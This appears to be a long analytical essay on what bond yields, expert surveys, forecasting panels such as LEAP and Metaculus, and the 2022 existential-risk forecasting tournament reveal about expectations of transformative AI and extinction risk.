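Long-term real rates have risen since 2022. The US ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of that year and 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, reported a slightly higher figure four days later. If investors in 2022 saw no chance of extinction within ten years, and fear of extinction explained the whole rise, they would now put the chance of it happening within ten years at about 13%.

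Estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. AI probably explains much less than the whole rise. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the natural rate's movements in three-day periods around different kinds of news. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news about monetary policy for none of it, so they call the increase a puzzle.

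The more recent rise is also hard to interpret. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real yields rather than compensation for inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that much of the year's rise came from expectations of higher short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Investors might expect those higher rates because of an AI boom or because they think the central bank will keep policy tight for other reasons.

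### Bond yields fall when AI companies release models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for a more direct effect of AI on investors' beliefs. The current version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If these releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

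Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, yields changed less, and the change could easily have been chance. Andrews and Farboodi also repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates to see how often such large movements occurred without a release. After adjusting for the number of bonds they examined, they found that the result was statistically significant for periods of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for 30. The result is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence that investors respond to AI news.

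The fall is harder to interpret. In the simplest model, an average release reduced either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over thirty releases, the second figure adds up to nearly three points. Investors would have to have started out believing that the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance was at least 3%, and then lost that belief as AI improved. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the model leaves out something important.

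Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer and lowers their yields. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save much of their income. However, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download.

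Uncertainty can also hide a large change in expected growth. If growth varies around its average, the rule gains another term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth, which lowers interest rates because people who fear they may be poor save as a precaution. If σ is 1 and growth is certain, an increase in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the real rate by five points. Wachter and Wachter estimate that their risky 7% growth raises it by only about half a point. Rates can therefore rise modestly even when beliefs about AI change a lot, so they are a better test of confident forecasts than of uncertain ones.

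Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that explosive growth would raise both companies' future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so shares could rise or fall. A company that develops the decisive AI may be privately owned, or a government may take its profits. A chipmaker's high share price also cannot show that investors fear extinction, because the shares would be worthless if it happened.

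### What economic data can miss

Growth statistics are published within weeks, but new technology can take decades to change how firms work. Factories had electricity long before their owners redesigned them around it. A lack of faster growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what today's AI systems will eventually do, though it counts against predictions of immediate effects.

Output statistics can also miss benefits that people do not pay for. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation with a lawyer, the customer may be better off while measured output falls by $200. New goods also complicate the interest-rate test. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing by 2040 has a strong reason to save for it, even if they expect to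 be rich. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep money so valuable that the prospect of rapid growth would not raise interest rates, but this would not weaken the effect of expected extinction on those rates.

Investors may not have considered whether a singularity is near. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects. One explanation is that Silicon Valley is wrong, and another is that pension funds and banks, which hold many of the bonds, have not taken its forecasts seriously.

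Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the market is wrong can profit by betting against government bonds, and estimate that the possible gains exceed $1 trillion. They cite cases in which prices seemed to reflect information before it became public. For example, shares in lithium producers soared after the first hydrogen bomb tests, although nobody had announced that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when a singularity will happen.

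The trade is also risky. Rates may fall for years before they rise, and lenders may force the trader to close the position at a loss. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone overnight could not expect to collect, which is why Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance. Such a person could still borrow cheaply and spend the money now, but few people can borrow enough to affect the world's bond markets.

Low interest rates count against an early singularity only if the economic model is right and investors are well informed. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. A forecaster who attributes low rates to inattentive investors should say what evidence would show that investors had started paying attention.

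Production data would give almost no warning of a sudden transition. Suppose a new AI sector makes up 1% of the economy and keeps doubling in size. It will be as large as the original economy after fewer than seven doublings. If it doubles every year, statisticians will see growth accelerate for several years, but if it doubles every week, the change will be over before they publish the next quarterly figures. Neither slow growth today nor an investment boom is therefore evidence for or against a forecast of such a sudden change.

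Interest rates could still warn of a sudden transition, because the price of a thirty-year bond depends on what investors expect over all thirty years, including changes that haven't begun. If nobody foresees the transition, rates won't move either.

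## Surveys asking experts when human-level AI will arrive

Asking AI researchers what they expect is simpler than inferring investors' beliefs about AI from prices, as economists have to do. AI Impacts, the group that reanalysed MIRI's database, has asked researchers in several large surveys. Nobody can score the answers about human-level AI yet, but comparing them shows that some differ by decades.

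### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

The first survey took place in 2016. As Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the surveys of 2022 and 2023, which used almost the same questions. Some respondents answered about occupations instead of tasks. The last two columns give the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

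| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but this does not explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average.

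Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the respondents' forecasts reached 50%, not the typical respondent's date. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. When opinion is divided, a few answers can change the resulting date greatly. Suppose 49 of 100 people are certain that AI will arrive by 2040, and the other 51 are certain that it will arrive in 2090. The average curve reaches 50% in 2090, but if two of the 51 switch to 2040, it does so in 2040. The real answers were spread more evenly, so a few changes of mind would have mattered less.

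The response rate was 15%, and the people who replied may also have differed from those who did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers optimistic about their field. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this criticism in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, her team paid participants, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. One bias she measured would make the survey's dates too late, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner.

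Human-level AI would not in itself be a singularity, so the surveys also included questions about what would follow. In 2023 the median respondent thought it about as likely as not that, if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimates were a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at all jobs. All three figures were the same in 2016, although researchers had since come to expect human-level AI sooner.

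### Every task or every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. The chance that machines can do every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do every task. But in all three surveys, the forecast date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks.

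The two questions went to different people, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. But the questions were assigned at random, and groups that large should hold nearly the same beliefs.

A bettor could profit from the two groups' forecasts whatever happens. The tasks group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. The occupations group gave a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies about 15% by 2047 if its curve rose in a straight line. The bettor buys a ticket from the occupations group for 15 cents that pays $1 if machines can do every occupation by 2047, and sells the tasks group a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if they can do every task by then. This leaves the bettor 35 cents ahead. If the tasks ticket pays out,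 so does the occupations ticket, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two payments cancel. If the tasks ticket doesn't pay out, the bettor owes nothing. A critic can therefore say in 2023, without knowing anything about AI, that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

Such a coherence check cannot show which forecast is wrong, and passing it is little evidence that a forecast is accurate. Someone who gives the year 2300 for both tasks and occupations would pass, but may be wrong by centuries.

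The gap might arise because only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Without that assumption, the chance for tasks is at least 50% times the chance of no disruption. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, the chance for tasks would have to fall to 15% without it, so respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding a major disruption before 2047 at 30% or less. That is far more pessimistic than most researchers seem to be.

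The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all occupations. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) adds that respondents may have associated occupations with physical work, or may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although the question told them not to.

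The 2016 answers contain a similar conflict about one job, AI research. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but expected the automation of AI research to take 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on when machines can do AI research.

Two questions with the same meaning got different answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, answers in the first format put it 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

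They accept that these framing effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, but point out that the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly good. That is true when people's errors cancel out. If the wording of a question pushes nearly everyone towards later dates, a larger sample will not correct this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individuals disagreed. This is fairer than quoting 2047 alone, though neither group gave the combined date.

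The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates because the wording of the questions stayed the same. The forecast dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier. Even the question format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Researchers had therefore come to expect human-level AI sooner, even if 2047 is a poor guide to when they expected it.

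### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the institute asks new questions of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the institute will be able to see which panelists were accurate and what they predict for later years.

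The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

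These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. With that included, the probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The institute's own heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", omits the condition that the panel eventually agrees.

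For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article instead defines the date as the first year in which an AI product on the market outperforms the best human at nearly all non-physical work tasks. Neither definition is stricter in every case. A system that beats 95% of lawyers, accountants and programmers, but not the best of them, could meet the detailed criteria above but not the footnote's definition. The reverse could be true of a system that beats everyone at nearly all these tasks but costs $10,000 an hour or is hopeless at one small occupation. The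 reported figures refer to the detailed criteria, so anyone who quotes 2050 should also quote those criteria.

Comparing surveys is also risky because they define human-level AI differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of about 2040 to 2050 for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a threshold of 90% of economically relevant tasks. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, so in those respects it should be easier to meet than the 2023 definition of high-level machine intelligence, yet LEAP's experts gave a later date. That difference could reflect LEAP's panel, which includes many people who are not AI researchers, or its requirements that AGI be on sale and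 win a majority vote, so it does not show that experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026.

The vote solves a real problem. People may argue for years about whether a system performs well enough in "every" occupation, but anyone can count votes. The disadvantage is that panelists have to predict both the technology and one another. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the panel would recognise AGI 90% of the time if it existed, and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it did not. The forecaster's chance of a majority vote is then:

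P(vote) = 0.9 × P(AGI) + 0.2 × (1 − P(AGI))

If the forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance, the chance of a yes vote is 76%, which is close to the forecast. If the forecaster gives it 10%, the chance of a yes vote is 27%. Using a vote to resolve forecasts therefore distorts those of unlikely events most, including the arrival of AGI within the next few years.

LEAP is also due to run only until 2028, so a question about agreement before 2100 can be settled only if somebody keeps the panel going, or at least guesses what its members would say. Most of the present members will be dead by 2100. Their replacements might have different ideas about what counts as outperforming a professional, and whoever chooses them will have some influence over the result.

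### When a share of votes became a probability

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily asking about a vote can confuse forecasters and their readers. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days. The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, presented this predicted vote share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

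The share of experts expected to say that an event happened can differ greatly from the probability of the event. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical post from November 2025, illustrates this with a volcano. If the volcano erupts, practically all volcanologists will say so afterwards, and if it does not, practically none will. Someone who sees a 49% chance of an eruption should therefore predict that 0% of them will report one, and someone who sees a 51% chance should predict 100%.

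Forecasts of AI progress are less clear-cut, but the same problem arises. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it otherwise. The most likely share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 15%, and the average share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 15%, or about 31%. The panelist could reasonably give either number, but neither is the 23% chance they assign to rapid progress.

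One of the report's authors replied that asking experts to predict the panel's verdict lets the institute reward accurate answers, which it could not do if it asked only for private opinions about a vague scenario. That justifies asking about the panel, but not reporting the answer as a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. We still don't know what respondents meant by their answers, and some of them probably gave a probability, as the report's authors had assumed.

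The critic also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. People who expected less had to choose that scenario anyway, and its place at the bottom of the scale may have made faster progress seem normal. But the report's author said some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

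The AGI question of 2026 avoids the main error because panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, rather than the share that will, but they still have to predict a vote.

### Tests instead of votes

In its best-known question about AGI, the forecasting website Metaculus defines it as a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and score highly on exams in many subjects and on programming problems. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests, including school mathematics and an old video game.

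A list of tests leaves less room for argument than a vote, although people still have to judge the Turing test. But the date depends on the hardest test. If AI systems could do all office work but robots still handled small parts badly, LEAP's panel might announce AGI while the Metaculus question stayed open, and the Metaculus forecast would mainly be about robots' dexterity. The weaker list has the opposite problem, since a system might pass every test on it and still be unable to do most jobs. Forecasters add further error if they answer according to their general idea of AGI without reading the criteria closely.

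Metaculus forecasts have also moved earlier. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so the expected wait fell from about sixteen years to six.

### How a rational forecaster changes their mind

Critics can describe such changes as proof that nobody knows anything, and defenders can describe them as learning. Probability theory offers some help in deciding between them. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2050. Good news next year would raise this to 60%, and bad news would lower it to 15%. The figure of 30% makes sense only if good news has a chance of one third:

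(1/3) × 60% + (2/3) × 15% = 30%

In general, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster who knows that next year's figure will be higher should raise today's figure.

The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, not to median dates. As the example of a steady yearly chance showed, a forecaster's median date can move later every year without any mistake. A rational forecaster's median might move later during several uneventful years and then jump a decade earlier after a breakthrough.

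There is also a limit to how much rational forecasters should change their minds. Let p be the first probability and o the outcome (1 or 0), as in the Brier score. All the revisions, including the last one when the outcome becomes known, add up to o − p. Each revision averages zero given what the forecaster knew before it, so revisions at different times are uncorrelated, and their squares add up on average to the expected value of (o − p)²:

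Average total of squared revisions = p(1 − p)

For a forecast of 30%, the limit is 0.21. A forecaster who swings between 20% and 60% every year adds 0.16 (the square of 0.4) each time and passes the limit in the second year. This could happen once by bad luck, but someone who does it on many questions is overreacting to news. An evaluator can detect this before most of the events are decided.

By this standard, the thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is not very large. The 2022 forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 if the probability rose at a constant rate. The 2023 forecast gave 50% by 2047. The squared revision is only 0.03, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 is enough to justify it. Christiano thought that a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad would be evidence of that strength. Researchers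 who had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 could reasonably have revised their forecasts by as much. The shift looks dramatic in years because the probability in the 2022 forecast rose by little more than one percentage point a year.

AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so only LEAP, which questioned the same panelists in 2025 and 2026, can track how individuals changed their minds. The panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Their average estimates rose only modestly between the two surveys, a period of rapid progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

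Experts' forecasts may have been too modest. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test was small, with GPT-5.2 solving 5 of 15 problems, but the forecast was off by years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also found that most groups underestimated progress more widely over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

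Repeated errors in one direction are a better reason to distrust forecasts than large revisions are. Forecasters who are surprised by fast progress year after year should suspect that it will surprise them again, and adjust their forecasts now. But the surprises may share a cause. If they do, many errors are little more evidence of a bias than one error would be, as with Kurzweil's closely related predictions.

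Errors on near-term questions also don't show how wrong the long-range dates are, because the last obstacles to AGI may be harder than the ones AI has just overcome. The long-range forecasts will take a long time to test. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. If 2028 begins without it, the likelihood ratio favouring a sceptic who had said 0% over the survey will be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

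## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks

Forecasts of AI in 2100 can't be checked for decades, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later started LEAP, asked the same people about the next few years and about the end of the century. If those who were right about 2024 tended to agree about 2100, that would be a reason to believe their forecasts for 2100. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 172 questions. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change.

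### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in a podcast interview, *#200 – Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the winners received cash.

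These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | 75% | 87% |

"Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The two groups agreed about natural disasters, for which there is a long record, so the experts' greater worry did not extend to every risk. Both groups also thought AGI likely by 2100, although only five AI experts answered that question. They disagreed mainly about what AGI would do. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by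 2100 at 1% and the AI experts put it at 6%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

Some of the figures are unreliable because they come from so few experts. During the tournament, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question afterwards, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

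Discussion changed few forecasters' minds. Beforehand, the superforecasters had put extinction from AI at 0.5% and the AI experts at 6%. By the end, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger puts little weight on even this change because news during those months may have caused it. Dropout may also have contributed. A reader of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would fall without anyone changing their mind.

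Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalls an expert who relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody on his team with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought participants had to divide their effort among too many questions. But better debate might not have produced much more agreement. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk each spent 50 to 100 hours on that subject alone and hardly converged either.

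Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. The institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed them the true probabilities of some rare events and asked them to answer again in odds. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, while the gap between superforecasters and experts was only eightfold. Some people chose the lowest probability offered. Experts and superforecasters are more used to such numbers, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the institute had not tested this by September 2024.

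### Paying people to predict one another

The institute set money aside to pay accurate forecasters on the short-run questions in 2024 and 2030. This would not work for the 2100 questions, because most of the participants will be dead by then. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group will forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might produce honest answers. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. All three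 outcomes are stable, because anyone who switched to a different number would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

The argument depends on both assumptions, and the second is doubtful for AI risk. The tournament's superforecasters and experts worked on that question for months and still gave very different answers.

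A little algebra shows when honesty pays. In a model that Karger and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a forecaster who announces the number f gets

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C

where θ is the true answer, m is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C is the cost of the effort. If x is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and y is what the forecaster expects others to say, the best announcement is

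f = (αx + πy)/(α + π)

A forecaster who thinks the others' errors will cancel out expects their average forecast to match her own belief, so she does best to announce what she believes. But if she believes a risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best announcement is 3.25%. A larger prize encourages more research, but it also pulls her announcement closer to 1%.

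Honest forecasters can also earn high reciprocal scores when they make the same error. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Anyone who predicted that the superforecasters would say 2.3% would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, even though AI reached the standard.

Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method can fail, including laziness and collusion between friends on different teams. Private information is a subtler problem, because a forecaster who finds an important article that nobody else will read scores better by ignoring it. They suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But the person who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the team's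 median.

Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, with ten questions on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for coming closest to the truth, and another, the reciprocal group, for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group was awarded prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third, though the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the first on a measure that covered the full range of each forecast. This is good evidence that the method works when the panel is accurate. The superforecasters were the most accurate on these questions, so predicting their answers was much like predicting the truth. No experiment has shown that the same is true for questions about 2100.

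In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five. These scores may not be a good reason to believe the lower figures. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may have already known their colleagues' opinions, because they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

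Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how much risk others saw. They misjudged other people's opinions, but did not necessarily misjudge AI risk itself. If people tend to assume that others agree with them, anyone with an unusual view will get a low reciprocal score, even if the view is correct.

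These payments did not distort the headline forecasts of extinction, because participants reported their own beliefs separately and earned nothing for them. The payments therefore also gave participants no direct incentive to make those beliefs accurate.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the Olympiad:

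| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the four ratios. But all four depend on how fast AI improved in general. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1.

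Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

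Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In 2024, Karger had expected such a "muddled" result and had guessed that the experts might do better on AI. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

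Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, but they would be poor guides to a singularity. The no-change rule, applied strictly to the Olympiad question, assigns zero probability to a gold medal and so earns the worst possible score.

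### Scoring the Olympiad gold medal

The Olympiad result shows how much a comparison between forecasters can depend on the scoring rule. Lower scores are better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |

The institute asked in which year AI would win gold, so these probabilities presumably come from each group's spread of dates. The Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² and (1 − 0.086)², both near 1, which is the score for giving the event no chance. At such low probabilities, each extra percentage point lowers the score by only about 0.02, so the experts' extra 6.3 points lowered their score by about 0.12.

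The difference between two logarithmic scores depends on the ratio between the probabilities. The experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the two groups' scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3.7, which is 1.3. If the superforecasters had said 0.023% instead of 2.3%, their Brier score would have risen by less than 0.05, but their logarithmic score would have risen by 4.6. The Brier score therefore hardly distinguishes between thinking an event unlikely and thinking it almost impossible. This is a serious weakness for rare events, because the whole dispute may be about whether a risk is 3% or 0.38%.

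The experts did about as well as Paul Christiano, who gave 8%, and worse than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave 16%. People forecasting in 2025 were also unsure, even though they had three more years of evidence, which makes it unfair to compare the earlier forecasters with them. The price on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market about Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, implied a chance above 80% at one point after OpenAI released its o1 models, which work through problems at length before answering, but only 45% shortly before the contest. The Brier score would have been 0.02 at 85% and was 0.30 at 45%, so the crowd was more accurate months earlier.

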